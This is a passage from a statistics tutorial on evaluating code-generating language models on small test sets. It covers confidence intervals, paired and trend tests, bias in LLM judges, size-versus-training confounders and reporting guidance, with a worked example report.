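For a single model's average on a bounded scale, a t-interval can extend past the end of the scale. Suppose a model's code gets an average of 0.95 on a 0-to-1 scale, with a standard deviation of 0.12 over 16 functions. The t-interval runs from 0.89 to 1.01. A logit-transformed interval avoids this by working with ln(m/(1 − m)), where m is the average. One version has three steps:

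- Transform the average: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.
- Divide the standard error by m(1 − m), which gives 0.03/0.0475 = 0.63, and calculate the t-interval on the new scale: 1.60 to 4.29.
- Transform the ends back, which gives 0.83 to 0.99.

Arawjo recommends a logit-based t-interval for bounded numeric scores on small sets, which matters most near the ends of the scale. Rescaling the mean difference of 0.4 from its possible range of −4 to +4 and applying this method gives practically the same interval as before. For paired 1-to-5 ratings, Arawjo prefers a Bayesian interval.

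The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is an alternative to the t-test that depends less on a few large differences. It drops the functions with no difference, ranks the rest by the size of the difference regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks in each model's favour. Tied differences share the average of their ranks. In the example, three differences are zero and 13 remain. The ranks in the larger model's favour add up to 67 and the others to 24. If the differences were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 13% of the time, so the p-value is 0.13. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.09.

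```python
import numpy as np
from scipy import stats

d = np.array([2, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1] + [0.5]*5 + [0]*3 + [-1]*3)

t = stats.ttest_1samp(d, 0)
t.pvalue                       # 0.09
t.confidence_interval(0.95)    # -0.07 to 0.89
stats.wilcoxon(d).pvalue       # 0.13
```

All these methods except the Wilcoxon test treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and even that test compares the sizes of differences. Raters may not use the scale so evenly. An ordinal model assumes only that the ratings are in order. For each cut-off j from 1 to 4, it sets

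log(P(rating > j)/P(rating ≤ j)) = b + u + w − cⱼ,

where b is the larger model's advantage (zero for the smaller model), u allows for the function, w allows for the rater, and cⱼ is the position of the cut-off. The software estimates the cut-offs, so they needn't be evenly spaced. In R, the ordinal package fits this with `clmm(rating ~ model + (1 | fn) + (1 | rater), data = ratings)`, using the individual ratings rather than averages.

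The result is an odds ratio, eᵇ. If it is 2, the chance of a rating of at least 4 might rise from 50% to 67%, and the chance of a 5 from 20% to 33%, for the same function and rater. The model assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every cut-off, and ratings of 16 functions by two raters are too little data to test this well. If nobody gives a 1 or a 2, the lowest cut-offs also can't be estimated. With so few functions, the t-interval is easier to explain, and the ordinal model is more useful for checking whether the conclusion depends on treating the ratings as evenly spaced.

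### Scoring only the code that passes

The example scores only functions that both models pass. Many evaluators instead score all of each model's passing code, because readable code is of little use if it doesn't work. The two averages then cover different sets of functions. Here, the larger model's average would cover 23 functions and the smaller model's 18, and the larger model's extra functions are probably harder.

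Suppose the two models write equally readable code for any given function, rated 4 on the 16 functions both pass and 3 on the harder functions only one passes. The larger model averages (16 × 4 + 7 × 3)/23, or 3.70, and the smaller model averages (16 × 4 + 2 × 3)/18, or 3.89. The smaller model appears to write more readable code only because it fails more of the hard functions.

A similar filter affects claims about a single model. Sergeyuk and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to solve 64 programming tasks, but kept only meaningful, executable solutions of at most 50 lines. For 15 tasks, no solution met these conditions. Most programmers found 93 of the remaining 120 snippets readable, but that figure covers only the code that passed the filter.

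Scoring all 30 answers from each model removes the imbalance and keeps the comparison paired. But a wrong answer can be easy to read because it leaves out the difficult part. An empty function has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, the best possible value. Some tools also can't process code with syntax errors, so the scores again cover only a selected subset of answers.

Scoring readability only on functions that both models pass compares the models on the same tasks and excludes broken code. These functions are likely to be the easier ones, so the result is weak evidence about readability on hard functions. The comparison also uses only 16 of the 30 functions, and five models could have even fewer passes in common.

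Researchers can report correctness and readability together. The simplest way is to give each model's pass rate on all 30 functions next to the readability difference on the 16 functions both models passed. Another is to count the functions for which a model's code passes and is rated at least 4. Each function then has a yes-or-no result, so the Wilson interval and McNemar's test still apply to all 30. If 15 of the larger model's answers meet this standard, its interval runs from 33.2% to 66.8%. The result depends on the threshold, so researchers should choose it before seeing the ratings.

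*Beyond Pass@k* reports a composite score for readability, style and ease of review alongside pass@1. The two measures had a correlation of 0.92 across six models, but with so few models the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.99. The composite might therefore add very little information beyond the pass rate, or a good deal. Separate figures are more useful than a single blended score for choosing a model, because teams differ in how much readability they would give up for a higher pass rate.

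### Why high agreement doesn't make a judge safe

Researchers who use an LLM judge usually check it against people on a small sample, report high agreement and then run ordinary tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo simulated this with judges that had various biases and amounts of random error. The conditions he compared were truly equal, so every significant result was a false positive. For 1-to-5 ratings, the false positive rate was highest when agreement on common measures was around 0.80 to 0.90, which many researchers call "almost perfect". It fell to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail judgements, higher agreement lowered the risk, but the false positive rate was still about 37% at a Cohen's kappa (another agreement measure) of 0.81.

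If a judge is biased, making it more consistent can produce more false positives. Suppose two models' code is equally readable, but the judge gives the larger model an average of 0.3 extra points because it writes longer comments. If the judge's paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a t-test on 30 functions will be significant less than 20% of the time. With the same bias but a standard deviation of 0.5, the test will be significant almost 90% of the time. The second judge agrees better with people about which functions are readable, but its consistency also makes its bias more likely to show up as a significant difference between the models.

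The exact rates depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, so they don't predict how often a particular judge will give a misleading result. A bias that affects both models equally, such as general leniency, cancels out in a paired comparison. But judges tend to favour longer answers and their own output, and these biases can easily affect one model more than the other.

Arawjo also gives an example with real scores. Six language models rated 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and he averaged their ratings. In a sample of essays, the average agreed with trained human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, usually considered "substantial". A test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human ratings of all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models' main error was rating essays on one topic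 0.15 points too high.

### Correcting a judge with human ratings

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human ratings to estimate the judge's bias and remove it. Suppose a team has 200 functions that both models pass. To compare the models' readability, it would take these steps:

1. Have the judge score both models' code for all 200 functions. Its mean difference is 0.50 points in the larger model's favour.
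2. Choose 40 of the functions at random and have people rate both models' code for them. Their mean difference is 0.25.
3. Calculate the judge's mean difference on the same 40 functions. It is 0.55, so the judge favours the larger model by 0.30 points more than people do.
4. Subtract this bias from the judge's result on all 200 functions, which gives 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.
5. Calculate an interval that includes the uncertainty in both the judge's average and the estimated bias.

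The last step is essential because 40 functions give only a rough estimate of the bias. Subtracting 0.30 and then treating the 200 corrected scores as human ratings would make the interval too narrow.

A refined version gives the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = human mean on the sample + λ × (judge's mean on all functions − judge's mean on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. The software chooses λ from the data, so a poor judge gets little weight. In Arawjo's simulations, corrected versions of nine common tests kept the false positive rate close to 5%. On the essays, the corrected p-value was 0.31. When he repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of human ratings, the corrected test was significant 5% of the time.

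The correction assumes that the human-rated functions are a random sample and that nobody used them to tune the judge's prompt. In a small sample, the judge may match people on every function, and the method then assumes that the judge never makes mistakes. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary functions per condition, with one small error in each direction, much as Agresti and Coull add imaginary passes and failures.

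How much the judge helps depends on ρ², its squared correlation with people. The equivalent number of human-rated functions is

n/(1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)),

where n is the number that people rated and N is the number that the judge scored. If ρ² is 0.4, the 40 human-rated functions are worth about 59. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile at 0.4 or above and not worth using below 0.2. GPT-6.1 Sol's average correlation of 0.54 in Wang and Barr's comparison gives a ρ² of 0.29. The relevant correlation here concerns differences between two solutions to the same function, and it may well be lower.

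Human disagreement is another obstacle. Arawjo recommends combining people and judges only if people would substantially agree with each other, and the alphas of 0.14 and 0.23 for code readability are far below that level. The correction can align a judge's results with one group of raters, but another group might have different preferences.

Arawjo's software doesn't offer the method for 30 functions, because it requires at least 15 human labels and 50 judged items. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels. Removing the limits wouldn't help much. With ρ² at 0.4, the method with human ratings for 15 of the 30 functions would be about as informative as human ratings for 19, and people could simply rate all 30. For the 16 functions that both models pass, the method with 15 human-rated functions would be as informative as human ratings for 15.4. Rating both models' code for all 16 takes only 32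 judgements per person, so a team with a benchmark of this size should use human raters and hide which model wrote each answer.

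## Published comparisons of models of different sizes

Papers sometimes report that a smaller model beat a larger one on a small set of functions. Chance alone produces this result fairly often. Suppose the smaller model's true pass rate is 60%, the larger model's is 70%, and their results are independent. If S and L are the numbers of functions they pass, the probability that the smaller model scores strictly higher is

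P(S > L) = sum over k of P(S = k) × P(L < k).

On 30 functions, the smaller model wins 17% of comparisons and ties another 8%, so it wins or ties about one in four.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binom

k = np.arange(31)
table = np.outer(binom.pmf(k, 30, 0.6), binom.pmf(k, 30, 0.7))
np.tril(table, -1).sum()    # smaller model strictly ahead: 0.170
np.trace(table)             # tie: 0.077
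```

The next table gives the chance that the smaller model comes out strictly ahead, for three true gaps and three sizes of test set.

| True pass rates | 30 functions | 80 functions | 164 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 65% | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| 60% and 70% | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| 60% and 80% | 3% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

Reversals are rarer when both models tend to fail on the same functions. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, which Wang's measurements suggest is typical, the 17% risk falls to about 9%. But a paper that compares several pairs of models is more likely to contain at least one reversal. With five independent comparisons at 17% each, the chance is 61%.

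### Ladders of sizes and tests for a trend

With more models, the full ranking is even less likely to be right. If four model sizes have true pass rates of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% and their results are independent, a test of 30 functions ranks all four correctly, without ties, only 36% of the time. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to a little over half. If the results are independent but the pass rates are 5 points apart instead of 10 (55%, 60%, 65% and 70%), it falls to 12%. A random ordering would be correct 4% of the time.

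Testing each pair separately doesn't help much. Suppose models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters pass 15, 18, 21 and 24 of the 30 functions. The two-proportion test gives p-values between 0.37 and 0.44 for neighbouring sizes and 0.015 for the smallest against the largest. A Bonferroni correction for six pairs lowers the threshold to 0.0083, so none of the differences is significant.

A trend test uses all four results at once. Each model gets a weight that rises with its size, here −3, −1, 1 and 3, because each model has twice as many parameters as the one before. Multiplying the passes by the weights and adding them up gives

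−3 × 15 − 1 × 18 + 1 × 21 + 3 × 24 = 30.

If size made no difference, this total would be zero on average. Its standard error would be √(30 × 20 × 0.65 × 0.35), or 11.7, where 20 is the sum of the squared weights and 0.65 is the overall pass rate. The observed total is 2.57 standard errors from zero, so this test, called the Cochran–Armitage test, gives a p-value of 0.010.

If the true rates were 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the trend test would detect the rise about 74% of the time. A test of one neighbouring pair would detect its 10-point gap about 13% of the time, and a test of the smallest model against the largest, corrected for comparing six pairs, would detect a difference about 42% of the time. The trend test detects the rise more often because it combines small steps in the same direction and, as a single test, needs no correction.

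When all the models face the same functions, the paired version is better. It calculates the weighted sum for each function and checks whether the average is zero:

```python
from scipy.stats import ttest_1samp

# results: 30 rows (functions) by 4 columns (models), 1 = pass, 0 = fail
ttest_1samp(results @ np.array([-3, -1, 1, 3]), 0)
```

For unevenly spaced sizes, a sensible weight is the logarithm of the model's size minus the average logarithm.

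A trend across model sizes can be significant because of a single jump between the two largest models, even if scores are level across the smaller ones. The result also applies only to the models tested, and four models from one developer are weak evidence of how size affects code generation in general.

*Multi-LCB* (2026) tests four Qwen3 models, with 8, 14, 30 and 32 billion parameters, in 12 programming languages, with ten runs per score. Most of these models are larger than the small ones discussed here. Averaged over the languages, they solve 37.8%, 44.4%, 46.5% and 49.3% of the problems. Scores rise with size in eight of the 12 languages. In each of the other four, one model scores less than a percentage point below the next smaller one, but the smallest model still scores lowest.

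Model "size" can also be ambiguous. The 30-billion-parameter model in the ladder is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Counting only those parameters, it is the smallest of the four models, yet it beats the 14-billion-parameter model in nine languages.

### Twenty small code models

Hasan and colleagues compared 20 models, and in several cases a smaller model appeared to outscore a larger one. On HumanEval's 164 problems, OpenCodeInterpreter with 1.3 billion parameters solved 59% on a single try, while CodeLlama with 7 billion solved 30%. The scores are averages over ten generations per problem, rounded to the nearest percentage point. The published table does not give the results for each problem, which a paired test would require.

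Newcombe's interval for independent samples can still be calculated. The table below gives it for five of the upsets, treating each score as a single run on 164 problems. The intervals are probably somewhat too wide, because the calculation doesn't account for the pairing or the extra generations.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter 1.3B (59%) | CodeLlama 7B (30%) | 29 | 18 to 39 |
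| Phi-1 1.3B (52%) | CodeLlama 7B (30%) | 22 | 11 to 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B (44%) | CodeLlama 7B (30%) | 14 | 4 to 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B (51%) | CodeGemma 7B (42%) | 9 | −2 to 19 |
| Yi-Coder 1.5B (38%) | CodeLlama 7B (30%) | 8 | −2 to 18 |

Only the first three gaps have confidence intervals that exclude zero. A paired test on the results for each problem might well settle the last two, since Wang's figure for the gap a paired comparison can detect on HumanEval is about 8 points.

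These pairs attract attention because their gaps are surprising, so it is fair to correct for choosing them. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the gap needed for significance from about 11 points to about 20. Four wins by smaller models over 7-billion-parameter models remain significant after this correction. OpenCodeInterpreter 1.3B, Phi-1 and Qwen2.5-Coder 3B all beat CodeLlama 7B, and OpenCodeInterpreter 1.3B also beats StarCoder2 7B. Some models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters are therefore better than some with 7 billion on problems like HumanEval's.

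The 20 models include eight families with more than one size, and in all eight the larger model scored higher on HumanEval. If size made no difference, the chance that all eight comparisons would favor the larger models, or all favor the smaller ones, would be 1 in 128. OpenCodeInterpreter is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-Coder, and if the two are counted as one family, the chance is 1 in 64. On the other two Python benchmarks, no larger model scored below a smaller one from its family.

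The Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 44%, 51% and 62%. Calculated from the totals alone, the p-value is 0.20 for the difference between the 1.5 and 3 billion models and 0.04 for the difference between the 3 and 7 billion models. A trend test across the three sizes gives a p-value of about 0.001.

Hasan and colleagues sorted the models into three groups by size (up to 1.5 billion parameters, up to 3 billion and up to 10 billion). They tested the effect of size with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them. They report a p-value of 0.034 for pass@1 and conclude that size has a clear effect.

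Their calculation treats three benchmark scores from each of 20 models as 60 independent scores. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so this exaggerates the evidence, as pooling repeated generations does. Averaging each model's three scores first and comparing the 20 averages gives a p-value of about 0.29. The models with up to 1.5 billion parameters alone range from 1% to 54%, a much larger spread than the differences between the groups. The comparison within families is much better evidence for their conclusion.

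They also found no significant difference between programming languages (p = 0.46) and take this as a sign that small models generalise across languages. The median pass@1 was 25% in Java and 16% in C++. The same 20 models produced the scores in every language, but the test assumes a separate group of models for each language, so it could easily miss a real difference.

### One model before and after further training

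*CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026), a paper about a large collection of industrial source code, includes paired counts for a single model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters, before and after further training on that code. The original solved 79 of HumanEval's 164 problems (48.2%), and the retrained version solved 68 (41.5%). The original solved 21 problems that the retrained version missed, and the retrained version solved 10 that the original missed.

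Savenkov reports a p-value of 0.071 from the exact McNemar test. The mid-p version gives 0.0501, and the Bonett–Price interval for the loss runs from −0.1 to +13.3 points. All three results come from the same data, and they suggest some loss of ability but do not establish it. Without the paired counts, a test on the two totals would have given a p-value of 0.22.

HumanEval+ tests the same problems more thoroughly. The original model scored 39.6% on it and the retrained version 36.0%. Only the original solved 17 of the problems, and only the retrained version solved 11 others (p = 0.345). The stricter tests changed which answers counted as correct, and much of the apparent loss disappeared.

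For three other languages, Savenkov hadn't kept the results for each problem and had to use an unpaired test. In one of them, TypeScript, the score fell from 54.1% to 40.9%. The two Wilson intervals overlap (46.3% to 61.6% and 33.5% to 48.6%), but the p-value is 0.018. The difference would not be significant after a Holm correction for the five benchmarks. Scores fell on all five, but this is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be, because all five use the same two models and versions of the same HumanEval problems. Savenkov warns that about 160 tasks per language are too few to reliably detect differences of this size.

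### Rankings on larger tests

Even thousands of questions can be too few to separate models with similar scores. Chandrahas re-analysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, with his evalci library. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and one was between a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a lower-ranked Nemotron model with 340 billion.

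Chandrahas had only total scores, so he constructed artificial lists of right and wrong answers that matched them and ran an unpaired test. He notes that a paired test would probably leave fewer gaps unresolved. The three uncorrected p-values are about 0.02 to 0.03, so a typical correlation between models could easily make all three gaps significant. He also couldn't tell whether all nine scores came from the same test procedure. Still, the nine models span 20.5 points, or about six functions on a set of 30.

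Xu and colleagues measured how stable models' ranks are by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. They gave each model a range containing at least 80% of its simulated ranks, and put models in one tier if their ranges all included the same rank. Two of their benchmarks had 50 tasks. Five of seven models shared the top tier on the one that tests customer-service agents for an airline, and 19 of 81 did on the one that tests instruction following. On the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, two models tied for first place, but each ranked first in only about 30% of the resamples.

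*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues for reporting confidence intervals on ranks as well as scores, and builds the rank intervals from hypothesis tests. Among the four models with 15, 18, 21 and 24 passes, no pair differs significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. By this method, each model could rank anywhere from first to fourth, even though the trend test shows that pass rates rise with size.

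### What else changes with size

All these calculations concern chance in the selection of tasks or in the generations. A larger model usually differs from a smaller one in more than size, and a confidence interval doesn't account for the other differences. If the larger model is also newer and had better training data, testing more tasks will measure the combined effect more precisely but won't show how much of it is due to size.

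**Model family and training.** OpenCodeInterpreter 1.3B scored 27 points more on HumanEval than DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the model it is based on. The two models are the same size, but the gap between them is larger than most of the gaps between models of different sizes. Age also matters. The PolyCoder and InCoder models, from 2022, have the lowest average scores of the 20, including the 6.7B version of InCoder. *SynConfRoute* (2026), a study of 29 code models, also starts from the expectation that family and specialised training matter more than the number of parameters.

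In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) tested models that allow size and training to be compared separately. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder differ mainly in size, while the 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder differ mainly in training. Comparing the 7-billion coding model with the 14-billion general one would mix the two effects.

**Quantization.** To save memory, people often store a model's parameters with fewer bits, which can lower its scores. *SynConfRoute* runs its small and mid-range models in a 4-bit format and its large models on different software. If a small model trails, the compression may explain part of the gap. Hasan and colleagues avoided this problem by running all 20 models in the same 16-bit format. For someone with limited memory, though, the fairest comparison may be between models that need the same amount of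 memory. The parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 3.5 GB at 4 bits each, the same as those of a 1.75-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

**Prompts and settings.** Nogueira and colleagues found that showing a model the errors from its failed attempts consistently improved its results, while adding one worked example to the prompt helped only slightly. A comparison is therefore unfair if only one model sees its errors. It can also be unfair if one model is tested with more prompts than another. *SynConfRoute* tests most of its large models with zero to five examples in the prompt, but its small ones with only zero or one. Taking each model's best score would favour the large models, because the best of six noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of two.

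Generation settings may explain why the same model gets different scores in different papers. Hasan and colleagues measured 51% for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B on HumanEval, using ten generations at a temperature of 0.2. Savenkov measured 48.2% for the same model, using one greedy generation. A reader who compared a model from one paper with a model of a different size from the other could mistake such a difference for an effect of size.

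**Leaked tasks.** Larger models tend to memorise more of their training text, so benchmark tasks that leak into that text may raise their scores more. Before retraining his model, Savenkov removed the 907 of 404,720 training files that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark solution. The matches involved only ten tasks, and most were probably common snippets of code rather than copied answers. The check did not cover the original model's training data. If only the larger model has memorised two functions in a set of 30, its lead can grow by up to 6.7 percentage points.

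Comparing models from one family, with the same precision, prompts and settings, removes many of these differences, but developers may still train different sizes on different amounts of data. The cause of the gap matters less to someone only choosing between two available models, as long as the test conditions match those of actual use.

### What small sets can show

Small test sets detect large gaps much more reliably than small gaps. If two models have true pass rates of 40% and 80% and their results are independent, the weaker model scores higher on a set of 30 functions less than once in a thousand tries, and a significance test detects the difference about 90% of the time.

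Sharma and colleagues found even larger gaps with 80 problems per language. They tested six coding agents, all built on large commercial models, in obscure programming languages. In Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 of the 80 problems (80%, Wilson interval 70.0% to 87.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same developer, solved 12 (15%, 8.8% to 24.4%). At similar pass rates on 30 problems (24 and 5 passes), the intervals would still be far apart, at 63% to 90% and 7% to 34%.

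The difference between Sonnet and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 is less clear. Haiku solved four of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and its interval of 2.0% to 12.2% overlaps Sonnet's. Each agent's count varied by at most two problems across three separate sessions, but this shows only that the agents are consistent on these 80 problems.

The intervals are also likely to be too narrow, because the agents reuse code from earlier problems, which makes their results correlated. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the correlation but wrongly suggest reading the intervals as conservative. Their pooled intervals also treat the results from four languages as 320 independent results, although the same 80 problems appear in each language. These faults matter little for a gap of 64 against 12, but they could matter for 12 against 4.

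The choice of tasks can separate models more than the number of tasks. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Opus scored 79.6% and Sonnet 79.2%, and all six agents were within 6.6 points of each other. Their average scores across the four obscure languages spanned 88.4 points. Kimi K2.5 was ahead of Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-bench Verified but came last in the obscure languages, so a clear ranking on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

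Small, carefully written sets can be more useful than large general ones. Hamdi and colleagues have only 17 finite element tasks, so each counts for 5.9 points, but an engineer who needs finite element code may learn more from them than from hundreds of general exercises. Suppose a model's score on a large public benchmark differs by 15 points from its true pass rate on a team's own kind of code. A score on 30 functions drawn from the team's own work has a standard error of only 8 or 9 points, so it will usually be the better estimate.

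## Reporting practice, official guidance and a worked report

Several of the re-analyses above had to rely on total scores because the researchers hadn't published results for each problem. Many papers report even less. Chandrahas says the dominant practice is to give one accuracy figure per model and declare the model with the higher figure better.

### What published papers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results.

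The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then kept the 445 that presented a new benchmark or a substantial change to an old one. One reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. A second reviewer did the same for a random 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

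The 16% includes papers with any uncertainty estimate or test, suitable or not, so the share with sound statistics is probably lower. Reviewers' mistakes could have raised or lowered the figure. It also covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, not other papers that compare models, and about 25 of the 445 were about code generation.

Intervals for generalized accuracy assume that tasks were drawn at random, but only 17.1% of the papers in the review used random sampling for any of their tasks. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data sets that were easy to obtain.

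The missing statistics are partly due to evaluation software. Arawjo notes that two popular industry tools, promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, offered no uncertainty estimates when he wrote. LLM Comparator shows 95% intervals with no description of how it calculates them. He also criticizes his own earlier tool, ChainForge, for plotting bar charts without error bars.

Good reporting can be brief. In a short appendix, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) names the interval method for each kind of score and lists what the intervals leave out, such as errors by the LLM judge and differences between training runs. It also explains that some results use 10,000 bootstrap resamples because the intervals from 2,000 changed noticeably with the random seed.

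### What official guidance asks for

NIST released draft voluntary guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), on 30 January 2026. According to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. In November it opened a separate draft for comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

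Arawjo reports that, under the AI 800-2 draft, evaluators should quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University quote the draft as identifying two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's answers and the selection of test items. They mainly recommend that NIST address reliability, which includes how consistently a system behaves from run to run, throughout the document rather than as an optional extra. They also object that the draft presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement because two models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, and they use five runs per task in their own work. They don't discuss which interval to use on a small set. Five runs on 30 functions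 would show which functions a model solves only sometimes, but would do little to narrow the confidence interval for its score on functions outside the set.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published advice for third-party evaluators. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and recommends several trials per item and, where possible, a power analysis to choose the number of items. Its only advice on reporting uncertainty is one sentence recommending "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals", and interpreting results is outside its scope.

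The Canadian AI Safety Institute went a little further the same month in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which proposes confidence intervals for "almost all evaluations". Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. Those are the Wilson limits (the Wald interval would be 76% to 90%), although the institute doesn't say which method it used.

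The institute's explanation has two weak points. It describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with similar questions, but a repeat has its own chance error, so its score would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time. The institute also compares models by checking whether their intervals overlap. This doesn't change the conclusion in its example, where the scores are 83 and 87, because the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.125 even if the second model got everything right that the first did, plus four more. With a larger gap, the same check could miss a real difference.

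In 2025, Baltes and colleagues wrote guidelines for software engineering studies that use language models. They call for "appropriate inferential statistics" and suggest options such as bootstrap comparisons, which Arawjo found are often unreliable on small sets. He complains that such guidance leaves practitioners to choose methods themselves, and that the concrete recommendations that exist tend to assume large benchmarks.

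The guidance doesn't specify an interval, which is reasonable because it has to cover many kinds of score and test sets of every size, and no single interval suits them all. But a team could technically comply by reporting a Wald interval of 100% to 100% for a model that passed all 30 functions, even though 30 functions are too few to rule out failures on others.

### The same result, reported twice

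Suppose the two models in the running example have 3 and 8 billion parameters. A typical paper might report the comparison like this:

> The 8B model clearly outperforms the 3B model, with a pass@1 of 76.7% against 60.0%. It also writes more readable code (3.9 against 3.5 out of 5).

A fuller version takes three short paragraphs and a table:

> Each model made one attempt at each of the same 30 Python functions, with the same prompt, 16-bit weights, a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.95. An attempt counted as a pass if the code passed every unit test. Code that crashed or ran for more than ten seconds counted as a failure. The 8B model passed 23 of 30 functions (77%, 95% Wilson interval 59% to 88%) and the 3B model passed 18 of 30 (60%, 42% to 75%).

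| | 8B passes | 8B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **3B passes** | 16 | 2 |
| **3B fails** | 7 | 5 |

> The 8B model scored 16.7 percentage points higher on these 30 functions (95% Bonett–Price interval −4 to +35 points). McNemar's mid-p test, which we chose in advance, gave p = 0.11, and the exact version gave p = 0.18. We cannot tell from these data which model would do better on other functions of this kind. Two programmers rated the code for the 16 functions that both models passed, without knowing which model wrote it. The 8B model's code averaged 3.9 out of 5 and the 3B model's 3.5, a difference of 0.4 points (95% t-interval −0.1 to 0.9). The raters agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha 0.25). The intervals do not account for leaked tasks, faulty tests or the choice of raters. We have no connection with either model's developer.

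### What each item is for

The counts show how much data lies behind a percentage. A pass rate of 77% could mean 23 of 30 functions or 126 of 164, and the Wilson interval is 29 points wide for the first and 13 for the second. Counts also reveal missing functions. If a team drops two functions on which the 3B model's code ran too long, without saying so, the model's score rises from 60% to 64%.

Naming the interval also prevents confusion about the number after "±". Many papers write a score as "60 ± 9" without explaining the 9. The 3B model's score could correctly be written as "60 ± 4" if the second number is the standard deviation between runs on the same functions, "60 ± 9" if it is the standard error for functions of this kind, or "60 ± 18" if it is the half-width of a 95% Wald interval. A reader who mistakes the 4 for the half-width of a 95% interval will think the score is about four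 times as precise as it is.

Readers can use the paired table to run their own paired test. With the interval for the difference, they don't have to compare the two separate intervals by eye. That interval also shows that a gap of 35 points is still possible, so readers are less likely to mistake a non-significant result for a tie.

Reporting an exact p-value, such as 0.11, is more useful than reporting "not significant" or "p > 0.05", which could mean 0.06 or 0.9. If the paper compares several models, readers can also apply a Holm correction to the exact p-values.

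The number of generations matters because a single reported score may be the best of several attempts. If a team runs the 3B model five times and reports only the best run, the score will be about 5 points too high on average. Reporting the temperature and top-p (which limits the model to its most likely next tokens) lets others repeat the test and helps explain why another paper's score for the same model differs. For similar reasons, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the model version, the company or software serving the model, and the exact version of the test code.

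A readability comparison essentially needs to state which functions the averages cover, because if failed functions are left out, a model can look better just by failing the hard ones. Given the agreement figure, two other developers might have preferred the other model's code.

### Which wording the results support

| Wording | Supported? |
|---|---|
| "The 8B model scored higher on these 30 functions." | Yes. This describes what happened. |
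| "The 8B model is better at functions like these." | No. The interval for the difference includes zero. |
| "The 8B model is probably better at functions like these." | Yes, if the paper states the prior. With a uniform prior the probability is 94.5%. |
| "The two models perform equally." | No. The 8B model could be 35 points ahead. |
| "The 3B model is less than about 32 points worse." | Yes, by a non-inferiority test at the 5% level, though few people would find it useful. |
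| "The 8B model writes more readable code." | No. The interval for the difference includes zero here too. |
| "Larger models write better code." | No. Two models can't show this. |

The tense in the first row matters because "Scores higher on these 30 functions" is a claim about benchmark accuracy, which means it should hold over repeated runs. It probably would here, since the lead is 17 points and the standard error of the difference is about 6 if both models vary between runs as much as the 3B model did in the earlier example with ten generations. But that variation can't be estimated from one generation per function, so the past tense is safer.

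"Tied" is another word to avoid. Arawjo's evalstats uses it for models that its tests can't distinguish, in verdicts such as "tied with Gemma as best". On 30 functions, two models with that verdict could have true pass rates 20 points apart, so "not clearly different" would be more accurate.

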